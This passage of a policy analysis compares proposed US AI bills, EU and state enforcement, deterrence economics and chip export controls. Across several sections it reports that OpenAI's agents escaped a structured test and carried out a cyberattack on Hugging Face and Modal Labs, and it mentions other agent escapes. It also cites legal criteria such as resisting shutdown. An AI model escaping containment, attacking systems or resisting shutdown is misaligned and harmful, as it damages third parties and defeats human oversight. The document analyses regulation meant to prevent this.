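| | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations | Companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from a system whose training compute would cost over $100 million | "Advanced AI" and all superintelligence |
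| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | Loss of control, resistance to shutdown, concealment, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | None; the pause would begin with the law |
| Government power | Commerce could suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown | Pause until a new agency has rules and model reviews in place |
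| Maximum penalty | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison for wilful breach | $20 million a day | "Corporate death penalty"; 20 years in prison |

### The FRONTIER Act

Most of the FRONTIER Act resembles the state laws, with more duties for bigger companies. Developers would count as "large" if they had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. They would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit, but could change the framework if they published a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February, unless federal minimum standards required it to keep one.

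A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and development spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic probably qualify. The verifier would have access to internal records and staff, and would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards were adequate. The bill defines safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

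That test could become easier to pass as models improve. Suppose a model has expected benefits worth 10 and a catastrophic risk valued at 4, and its successor has benefits worth 30 and a risk of 20. Both models pass, though the second model's risk is five times as large. The verifier could recommend corrections, but the bill sets no penalty for developers that don't make them. The department's rules might require some corrections.

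The power to issue emergency orders would be a much stronger restraint. An imminent catastrophic risk is a present or impending risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control. A verifier that found such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

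Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March. The developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. The decision would be due by 10 April at the latest, and the provisional order would lapse no later than 15 April. The Secretary could replace it with a final order lasting 90 days and renew that order on fresh findings. Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could review the provisional one only on constitutional grounds. Development could therefore stop for 45 days, three times as long as OpenAI's announced pause in August, before a court considered the evidence.

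The order would also normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. This addresses Pandit's objection to the EU's power of withdrawal, that a provider can switch models, though a developer could still train an unrelated one. An order would slow only the company it named, but the threat of one might make every developer more careful.

The same section would limit the executive by making its procedure the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would have to publish its final orders, with redactions, whereas in June 2026 it published neither its order against Anthropic nor its evidence. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force then, officials relying on imminent catastrophic risk would have had to use its procedure. Officials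 might still try to use export controls by giving a different reason.

The FRONTIER Act would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion. Under the bill, any "loss of control" of a frontier model is a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, and this category has no exception for tests. OpenAI would have had to report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that such an incident had occurred. It is less certain whether Commerce could have issued an emergency order. Agents were carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, which satisfies part of the definition, but officials would also have needed to show a material risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The model's unreleased status would not have prevented an order.

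### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. They would also have to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.

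If the department found that a covered incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to comply in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets no expiry date for an order, unlike the FRONTIER Act. Its list of possible measures covers running models and access to them but does not mention training. A company whose product was offline might therefore keep working on the next one.

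The bill would probably not have covered the intrusion that preceded it. A covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the intrusion began in a structured test. Lieu could argue that the agents had left the test once they reached the internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill applies to a company only if the company offers the system to third parties and has earned $500 million from it. The model in the test was unreleased, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so it had presumably earned nothing.

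Congress could fix this by amending the bill to cover unreleased models and to treat an escape from a test as an incident. The Homeland Security Secretary could make part of this change through the bill's annual updates to the definitions of covered companies and technology. Without the change, the bill would help most with failures after release, when customers already depend on the model and shutting it down does more harm to bystanders.

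### The proposed ban on superintelligence

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would go much further. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout development and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. The bill would also direct the United States to seek an international ban.

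Most laws let companies continue while regulators write the rules, which gives the companies a reason to delay them. Under this pause, developers would lose money until the agency was ready, so they would want it to open quickly. But a president who opposed the pause could end it within months by setting up a weak agency and approving its rules.

The definition of superintelligence is a bigger problem. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, as well as systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists other criteria, among them the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation and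 keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents had already entered secured systems in July. If that ability alone were enough, the ban would cover an existing model. If a system had to meet every criterion, developers could go considerably further before reaching the limit.

The pause would have been the surest way to prevent the Hugging Face intrusion. If the model counted as advanced AI, OpenAI could not lawfully have been developing it, so there would have been no agents to escape. The pause also has the highest economic cost of the three proposals, because it would stop work on models that would never escape. Other Democrats want narrower restrictions. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until Congress puts safeguards in place.

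### Liability for AI agents

Two further bills would create rights to sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents, according to Crowell & Moring. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, and Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act.

These bills are meant for victims like Hugging Face and Modal Labs. A clear right to sue would spare them a dispute over whether older computer-crime or negligence law applies when no person intended the break-in. If the right covered internal tests, a developer would have reason to pay for stronger containment before running them. The cost to the developer would depend on whether the victim could prove damages and how much a court awarded. The developer could keep training during the lawsuit.

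The FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers from most lawsuits. Someone harmed by a catastrophic failure could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. This might persuade more firms to accept the work, since few insurers would cover a share of a billion-dollar disaster. But the main risk to a careless verifier would then be losing its licence, which makes the department's supervision more important.

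### What could pass, and when

None of these proposals was close to becoming law in early December 2026. H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. The act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, but Trahan's rewrite has put that support in doubt. The status of the superintelligence ban is less clear. Crowell & Moring report that Sanders and Casar introduced it in both houses in September, but *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, called it "forthcoming" on 3 September.

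Lieu wants the kill-switch bill passed in the lame-duck session, the weeks before the newly elected Congress meets on 3 January. Crowell & Moring thinks Congress may instead pass restrictions on chip exports in that time. Any bill that is not law by 3 January lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. A kill-switch requirement has a small chance of passing before then if leaders attach it to a larger bill. The other proposals will almost certainly have to wait for the new Congress.

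Democrats will then control both houses. After the November elections, Lau and colleagues counted at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lieu will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House, and he too is drafting a bill that would set minimum federal standards for testing, auditing and disclosure. He says he would reject federal standards that prevent states from setting stricter ones. A new bipartisan caucus on AI safety has more than two dozen members.

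President Trump can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029, and AP reports that he has "bristled" at anything that could hinder the industry. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, the party would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, which would require four Republicans as well as every Democrat.

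Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, suggested to AP that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's March framework. That might win Trump's signature, but nothing in the framework would slow development. An emergency power has a somewhat better chance of becoming law than a general slowdown, because the administration showed in the Anthropic case that it wants to be able to stop a model. The administration may be less willing to accept the FRONTIER Act's limits on how it does so.

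Public opinion favours action of some kind. Besides the 64% who think AI is developing too fast, 56% of voters in an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined AI with data centres, some of those voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills. The poll also cannot show how many would support a pause in training.

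Democrats disagree about who should lead. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against a select committee on AI because it would take work from their own committees. State legislatures may act sooner, because Democrats gained full control of six more states in November and new state laws don't need Trump's signature.

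## Do these instruments change a developer's incentives?

The EU has one law for frontier models and one regulator to enforce it. In the United States, developers owe reports to several states, accept voluntary checks from federal agencies and auditors, and can receive an order from Washington with little warning. In early December 2026 the two systems compared as follows:

| | EU: AI Act (in force) | US: federal executive (in force) | US: state laws (enacted; New York's from January 2027) | US: FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act (bills, not law) |
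|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers duties | Over 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or designation by the Commission | National-security concerns, judged case by case | California and New York: over 10^26 operations, with the main duties above $500 million in revenue | FRONTIER: over 10^26 operations. Kill Switch: over $100 million in training compute and $500 million in revenue from the system |
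| Stage reached | Training to retirement, though coverage before release is disputed | Released models by order; unreleased ones by agreement | Published safety framework, report at release, incidents | FRONTIER: development, internal use and release. Kill Switch: systems offered to others |
| Who checks | AI Office and independent experts | CAISI, and auditors whom the companies hire | State officials; outside auditors in Illinois | FRONTIER: licensed verifiers. Kill Switch: Homeland Security |
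| Who can halt | Commission, within the EU | Commerce Department, through export licences | Nobody | Commerce (FRONTIER) or Homeland Security (Kill Switch) |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Export-control penalties; none under the accord | $1 million per violation in California; $3 million for repeat violations in New York | $10 million a day and prison (FRONTIER); $20 million a day (Kill Switch) |
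| Power used? | Information requests only | Yes, against two Anthropic models in June 2026 | Investigations reported | No |

Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that several American states were looking into the agents' escapes, according to ECO. She did not name the states or their legal grounds.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On that theory, the Commission would not have to win the whole argument over the Act's research exemption. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies to its questions.

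### When a penalty deters

A penalty deters a company when the expected cost exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. The expected cost is the chance of being caught and punished multiplied by the size of the penalty. In the two-firm example, a firm gains 31 by racing, whatever its rival does.

Suppose a law imposed an expected penalty of 32 on any firm that raced. A firm that raced alone would see its payoff fall from 81 to 49, below the 50 it could get by pacing. A firm whose rival raced would get 8 by racing and 9 by pacing. Both firms would therefore pace, and neither would pay the penalty. With an expected penalty of 2, a lone racer would get 79 and two racers would get 38 each, so both firms would still race and the law would only slightly reduce their payoffs.

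If regulators miss most breaches, the fine itself has to be much larger than the gain. With a one-in-four chance of punishment, it would have to exceed 124, more than the whole prize of 100. A company might not be able to pay that much.

To slow a race, the penalty must also apply to racing itself. The EU and state fines punish a developer for missing evaluations, filing reports late or breaching its own framework. A developer that completes this work can train as fast as it likes without expecting a penalty for its speed. The fines can discourage developers from skipping the required work, which takes a much smaller penalty than slowing a race would.

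### Fines measured against revenue

OpenAI's revenue gives a rough scale for these penalties. Reports conflicted over whether its annual run rate was $50 billion or $70 billion because the company first indicated the higher figure for September and then corrected it, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports no growth in the following two months. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI takes in about $137 million a day.

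The AI Act bases its maximum fine on turnover in the preceding financial year. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to leaked documents described by Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. The maximum fine based on that revenue is $392 million.

| Penalty | Amount | Equivalent in OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU maximum, on 2025 turnover | $392 million | 2.9 days |
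| California, one violation | $1 million | 10.5 minutes |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, per day | $10 million | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| AI Kill Switch Act, per day of defying an emergency order | $20 million | 3.5 hours |

A company can keep earning revenue while daily fines accumulate. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the daily penalty for defying a shutdown order would equal about 15% of OpenAI's daily revenue. The bill's ordinary maximum is only $2 million a day, Broadband Breakfast reports. The FRONTIER Act's prison terms might deter executives more, since they would have to serve those terms themselves and could not pass them on to shareholders.

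The EU's maximum fine is especially small relative to a fast-growing company's current revenue, because it is 3% of the previous year's revenue. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, so the maximum fine in 2026 would be $138 million, or about 18 hours of its present revenue. If the fourth quarter of 2026 only matches the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, and the maximum in 2027 will be about 11 times as large, at $1.5 billion, or eight days of present revenue. This assumes that the Commission uses revenue from the year before its decision, as it does in competition cases.

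Anthropic could easily pay either amount. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) report in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* that the company had about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June. The interest on that money came to more than $1 billion in six months, enough to cover the $138 million fine seven times.

Revenue is only a proxy for the gain from racing. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), so its daily revenue can't be treated as daily profit. The gain is the difference between a company's value if it raced and its value if it paced itself, which nobody outside the company can observe. Investors' valuations suggest it could be very large. If falling behind took 1% off OpenAI's valuation of $1.25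 trillion, the company would lose $12.5 billion in value, about 32 times the maximum EU fine based on its 2025 turnover.

Anthropic states in its prospectus that model versions released in the six months to September produced over 80% of its third-quarter revenue (quoted in OnlyCFO, *Anthropic’s S-1*). That is about $13.6 billion. If Anthropic had released those models later, some customers would have kept using older ones, so it would have lost only part of this revenue. Losing even a tenth of it would have meant nearly $1.4 billion less in one quarter.

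### The chance of being caught

These comparisons assume that a company pays the maximum, but it may well pay nothing. The Commission has already had to learn of some agent incidents from the press. The AI Office can also learn from businesses that build products on a model, which, as Mondaq explains, can file formal complaints against the model's provider. These businesses may notice a missing document or an undisclosed defect, but they are unlikely to see the details of a developer's tests.

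Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, the Commission seldom moves from suspicion to a fine. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* counts 20 preliminary findings of a breach and fines on three companies, with the largest fine at €550 million. Some proceedings have lasted for years. The Commission tells critics that its decisions must survive in court and that it wants better services more than fines. It recently closed a case against Facebook and Instagram after their owner, Meta, promised to make illegal content easier to report.

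A rate of three in 20 is a crude estimate, because several findings may concern one company and many cases remain open. At that rate, OpenAI's maximum fine of $392 million becomes an expected fine of $59 million, or about ten hours' revenue. That is too little to slow a race worth billions, but it could persuade a developer not to skip its evaluations to save $20 million. The AI Act may therefore secure more safety testing even if it does not affect the pace of training.

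### What losing the European market would cost

Restricting a model could cost its developer more than a fine from the Commission would. The Irish Times' *Anthropic’s Irish staff poised to benefit from IPO following €8.4m share awards* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Irish subsidiary, which sells Claude across Europe, had turnover of €308.4 million in 2025. At $1.12 to the euro, that is about $345 million, or 7.5% of Anthropic's total revenue.

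The true share is probably higher, because many customers buy Claude through cloud companies. These companies accounted for about 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), and 48% in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. If the Irish accounts included none of these sales, and Europeans used cloud companies as often as other customers, Europe's share would be about 14%. Eastmoney also reports that about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States. The EU's share must be well below that, because the third also includes Britain, Asia and other regions.

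At Anthropic's current annualised revenue of $68 billion, the two estimates come to about $5 billion and $9.5 billion a year. Even the lower estimate is more than three times the maximum fine the company could face, based on its likely 2026 turnover.

OpenAI's exposure is harder to estimate. TechRadar's *'The EU’s next chapter in AI is agentic'* describes an OpenAI report on "frontier firms", the top tenth of its business customers by AI output per active user. About 10% of these firms are in the EU and 65% in North America. If OpenAI's revenue were distributed the same way, it would earn about $5 billion a year in the EU, but the measure excludes consumers and does not account for prices.

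These sums are for a complete loss of the market, but the Commission can restrict only one model at a time, perhaps for a few weeks. Developers also have some choice over what they offer in the EU. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants Europe to build the infrastructure it needs*, Altman briefly considered leaving Europe in 2023 because he thought the AI Act overregulated the industry, then changed his mind. OpenAI and Meta have at times withheld individual products from the EU, which costs much less than leaving.

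The two-firm example can be used to estimate how much market access would weaken the incentive to race. Suppose that the EU accounts for a tenth of the prize and admits only firms that pace. A firm that raced alone would then get 72.9 instead of 81, still well above the 50 it would get by pacing. If its rival raced, a firm would get 36 by racing too, or 17.1 by pacing and having the European market to itself. The gain from racing would fall from 31 to about 23 if the rival paced and about 19 if the rival raced, so both firms would still race. For pacing to be the better choice in both cases, the EU would have to account for about 38% of the prize.

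Even then, the EU would need a different law, because the AI Act makes market access depend on a model's safety, not on how quickly its developer trained it.

### Disclosure, audits and licences

Disclosure affects a developer's incentives because other people can act on what it publishes. Customers may avoid a careless developer, investors may demand a higher return, and a victim's lawyers may find evidence. Disclosure can also help rivals that want to limit how fast they scale, since each can see whether the other is keeping its commitments.

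The best recent example comes from securities law. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus security failures involving four models and a month-long pause in training. The company had announced a pause in August, but without the legal liability that a prospectus carries.

Readers may learn of a danger and still want the company to continue. The prospectus devoted 94 of its 335 pages to risk factors, according to Muppidi and Hirsch, and warned that AI models could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The shares rose 17% on their first day. Buying them was not necessarily irrational, since shareholders would receive the profits from fast growth while other people would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe.

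Audits work by raising the chance that a developer is caught. Suppose a developer could save $100 million by neglecting its safeguards, and that the maximum fine is OpenAI's $392 million. With a 15% chance of punishment, the expected fine is $59 million, so neglect is still cheaper. If audits doubled the chance to 30%, the expected fine would be $118 million and compliance would be cheaper. Where there is no fine, as under the White House Accord, audits add nothing to the expected penalty, although they may still embarrass a company or alert its directors.

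Outside investigators can find out a good deal. METR established how many of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, but it did so after the damage was done and with the company's cooperation. Its success does not show that routine audits would prevent such attacks.

Auditors may also hesitate to offend the company that pays them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies paid by the issuers of mortgage securities gave top grades to many that later failed. Companies under the accord likewise choose and pay their auditors. The FRONTIER Act would lessen the problem by letting the Commerce Department license verifiers, who could lose their licence for lenient work. Developers would still hire the verifiers, however.

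Under a licence, a developer earns nothing from a model until it has shown that the model is safe enough. Delay therefore costs it revenue, which gives it a strong reason to produce the evidence early. A developer that faces only a fine can release the model while the regulator gathers evidence against it. Licensing also depends less on the regulator's chance of detecting a violation, because it is hard to sell a popular product secretly.

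The June 2026 order against Anthropic comes closest to a test, because it imposed a licence requirement and kept two models off the market for nearly three weeks. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic's second-quarter sales were $11.6 billion, or about $127 million a day. The actual loss is unknown, but if the order cut sales by a tenth for 18 days, Anthropic lost about $230 million, more than the maximum EU fine on its 2025 turnover.

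The case also shows the main weakness of licensing: officials must decide how safe a model has to be, and in June they published no standard. A cautious licensing office could block a useful model for months, while an understaffed one could approve whatever a developer submitted. A licence required only for release would also not restrict training or internal use. To restrain scaling, a government would have to license large training runs before they began, when it could test only smaller or earlier models.

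### Liability, insurance and taxes

Liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause. A developer that expects to pay for every accident will take precautions that cost less than the accidents they prevent, and the regulator doesn't need to know what those precautions are. Anthropic at least treats liability as a real cost, since it warns investors of product-liability claims in its prospectus, but that does not show that it trains more slowly as a result.

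Liability gives developers less incentive to prevent the largest disasters, because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. The Irish Times puts Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading at roughly $1.3 trillion. If a developer worth that much had a model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, its expected liability would be $1 billion, and it could pay for the damage in full. If the damage were $10 trillion, the expected harm would be $100 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss would be only $13 billion, or 13% of the expected harm. In practice, shareholders would lose even less, because victims would have to prove what caused the damage.

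Compulsory insurance could make developers pay some of that distant cost now. An insurer would charge a careless developer more, and the premium would be due every year even if no accident occurred. For a 1% annual chance of a $10 billion claim, the premium would be at least $100 million, and a developer that halved the risk would save about $50 million a year.

That is about nine hours of OpenAI's revenue, which again looks like enough to pay for better containment but far too little to slow training. A larger required cover would strengthen the incentive, but insurers price risks from past losses, and there is no record of catastrophes caused by AI. One failure could also affect thousands of policyholders at once, the kind of loss insurers try to exclude. Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to insure, so there is no direct evidence of how they would respond.

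A tax on training compute would directly make scaling more expensive. Developers would owe it even without a breach, investigation or accident, so they would be almost certain to pay. A 10% tax on the estimated $5.93 billion of computing that Anthropic used for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026 would have come to $593 million, over four times the maximum EU fine on its 2025 turnover. Rivals would pay the same rate, so the tax would not put any developer at a disadvantage.

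No European or American government taxes training in this way, and nobody has measured how much developers would cut back. A company competing for gains worth hundreds of billions might pay the tax rather than train less. Much of Anthropic's computing capacity is also under contracts it cannot cancel, so a tax on training might lead it to use more of that capacity to serve customers but would not soon reduce the total. The tax would also be difficult to collect, because developers would have an incentive to report computing used for research as computing used to serve customers.

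### When a weak standard lowers safety

A safety rule can also be worse than no rule. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a chain of two companies. A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use such as medical screening. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue.

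The game proceeds in this order:

1. The regulator announces minimum safety levels, or floors, for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The companies bargain over the generalist's share of revenue, δ.
3. The generalist raises safety from zero to β₀, at a cost of c₀β₀².
4. The specialist raises it further to β₁, at a cost of c₁(β₁ − β₀)².
5. The product earns revenue of rβ₁, which the companies divide as agreed.

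Either company can walk away, which leaves both with nothing. Because of the squared terms, each further improvement costs a company more than the last, so sharing the work is cheaper than leaving it to one company.

Laufer and colleagues prove that a safety floor that applies only to the specialist can make the finished product less safe. This happens when the floor is below the level the companies would have reached without regulation, and the generalist earns more by letting the specialist do the minimum than by investing as before. Such a floor exists for every revenue split that gives both companies a share.

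In their simplest case, c₀, c₁ and r all equal 1. If the companies share revenue equally and there is no regulation, each raises safety by 0.25, the product's safety reaches 0.5 and each company earns 0.1875. If the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49, the generalist can stop investing, because the specialist must reach 0.49 by itself or leave the market. The specialist stays because it still makes a profit of 0.0049. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

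A lower floor can reduce safety more. In this case, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires, and one just above 0.375 reduces safety by about a quarter. A floor below 0.375 has no effect because the generalist prefers to invest as before, while a floor somewhat above 0.5 increases safety. The range of harmful floors is wider when the generalist's revenue share is larger, which could matter in an industry with few frontier developers.

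Floors on both companies can have the opposite result. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, a third more than without regulation. The companies could not have achieved this by promise alone, because once the generalist had invested 0.5, the specialist would have earned more by stopping at 0.75. The generalist would have expected this and invested less. Economists call such a law a commitment device because it makes each company's promise believable.

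The generalist in this model corresponds to OpenAI or Anthropic, and the specialist to a company that builds a product on their models, such as a recruitment tool. Rules that cover only how AI is used therefore most closely match the backfiring result. The White House's March framework leans toward such rules because it relies on existing agencies. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have limited the states to rules on use for three years, although it also set federal duties for developers.

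The AI Act will regulate both model developers and the companies that build on their models once its high-risk rules begin in December 2027, so on paper it resembles the better case. But developers choose their own limits for acceptable risk. If the AI Office accepts whatever they choose, only the companies that build on their models will face a firm safety floor, and developers could leave some of the safety work to them. California's and New York's laws, by contrast, place duties only on developers. In a numerical example with three companies building on one developer's model, Laufer and colleagues found that a floor for the developer alone slightly improved safety in every use.

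The model fits ordinary product safety better than frontier risk. It assumes that customers pay for safety, that everyone obeys the floors and that a specialist can supply what the generalist left out. A recruitment company can test its tool for bias, but it could hardly make up for a developer's failure to control its agents. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face before any specialist had received the AI model. The economic model also has only one generalist, so it leaves out the race between developers.

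### The argument for a common binding rule

The idea of commitment does apply to that race. In the two-firm example, each firm expects a payoff of 40 when both race and 50 when both pace, so each would be better off under an enforced rule that reduced its payoff by less than 10. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve recursive self-improvement. A company in that position has a commercial reason to ask for a law that slows every developer.

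Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may explain why some companies call for regulation, since they would give something up to guarantee that others keep their side of a bargain. A binding rule would also take the place of an agreement between competitors, which antitrust law might forbid.

How severe the penalty must be depends on what keeps companies from pacing. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of danger, where firms pace if they expect their rivals to, credible inspection with a modest penalty might be enough. In the two-firm example, where each firm races whatever the other does, the expected penalty must exceed 31.

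Not every developer would welcome the rule. A firm that expected to win more than 62.5% of the prize in an open race would prefer racing to an equal split under the rule, because its expected payoff would be over 50 even with a 20% chance of disaster. A developer that thinks the danger is small would object for the same reason. The rule has to bind these companies too, or the others would be back in the race they wanted the law to end. It must also apply to something regulators can observe, such as large training runs, or companies will comply in public and race in private.

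Restraining one company does not change the incentives of the others. If a government holds firm A to a slow pace but leaves firm B free, B still gains 31 by racing. Emergency orders usually restrain a single company because they respond to a fault in a particular model. The US government came somewhat closer to a common restraint in June 2026, when it held back both OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's two models, but it did so through separate decisions and only for a few weeks.

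## Do limits on chips and power slow scaling?

Regulators could use a developer's chips and electricity to enforce a common rule on racing, because both are easier to observe than its research. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of those, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. A government with influence over these three companies can affect developers almost anywhere. The chips are housed in very large data centers, which need permits and a lot of power. The first six buildings of Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, part of OpenAI's Stargate project, had 618 megawatts of capacity, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026).

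### Export controls and the H200

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that a year later the Commerce Department extended the rules to weaker chips and to shipments through some 43 countries, because Chinese buyers were getting around the first version. In December 2024 the department added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. According to Squire Patton Boggs (2024), the 2024 rules are meant to delay China's development of advanced AI. Few other American rules are meant to slow AI development, and the chip rules apply only to foreign companies.

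President Trump partly reversed the policy in December 2025, when he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is one generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which China still cannot buy. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing H200 applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the US government collected a 25% tariff.

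Far fewer chips reached China than the licences allowed:

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Companies asked to ship, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Commerce Department approved | 879,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Reached mainland China | About 10,000 each for several companies |

The first two figures come from licensing records that a House committee published and include a comparable AMD chip (The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026)). The other two come from Reuters reports relayed by Financial Express and cover only the H200.

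Beijing caused much of the gap between approval and delivery. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports that a Chinese planning commission approves every purchase and makes companies keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. In July a Commerce official told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of H200-generation chips for the quarter to 25 October. For 600,000 chips, that would be only $4,000 each, far below the normal price, so those sales probably did not include most of the chips in Hong Kong. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China but gave no reason.

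### Renting the chips instead

Chinese companies could still rent chips they could not buy. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand imported large numbers of Nvidia chips and sold time on them to customers in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a 2023 rule banned exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but that it was unclear whether the rule covered renting.

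A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that the limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

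Linked data centres count as one, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid the limit by spreading a single training run across several buildings. Data centres already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chips going to the four Asian countries and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that reports its shipments every month. It replaces the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers but was never enforced.

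A rough calculation shows how tight the limit is. An H200 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, the model with 400 billion parameters described earlier, which needs 3.6 × 10^25 operations, would take:

- 3.8 years on 750 chips
- 3.5 months on 10,000 chips
- 10 days on 100,000 chips.

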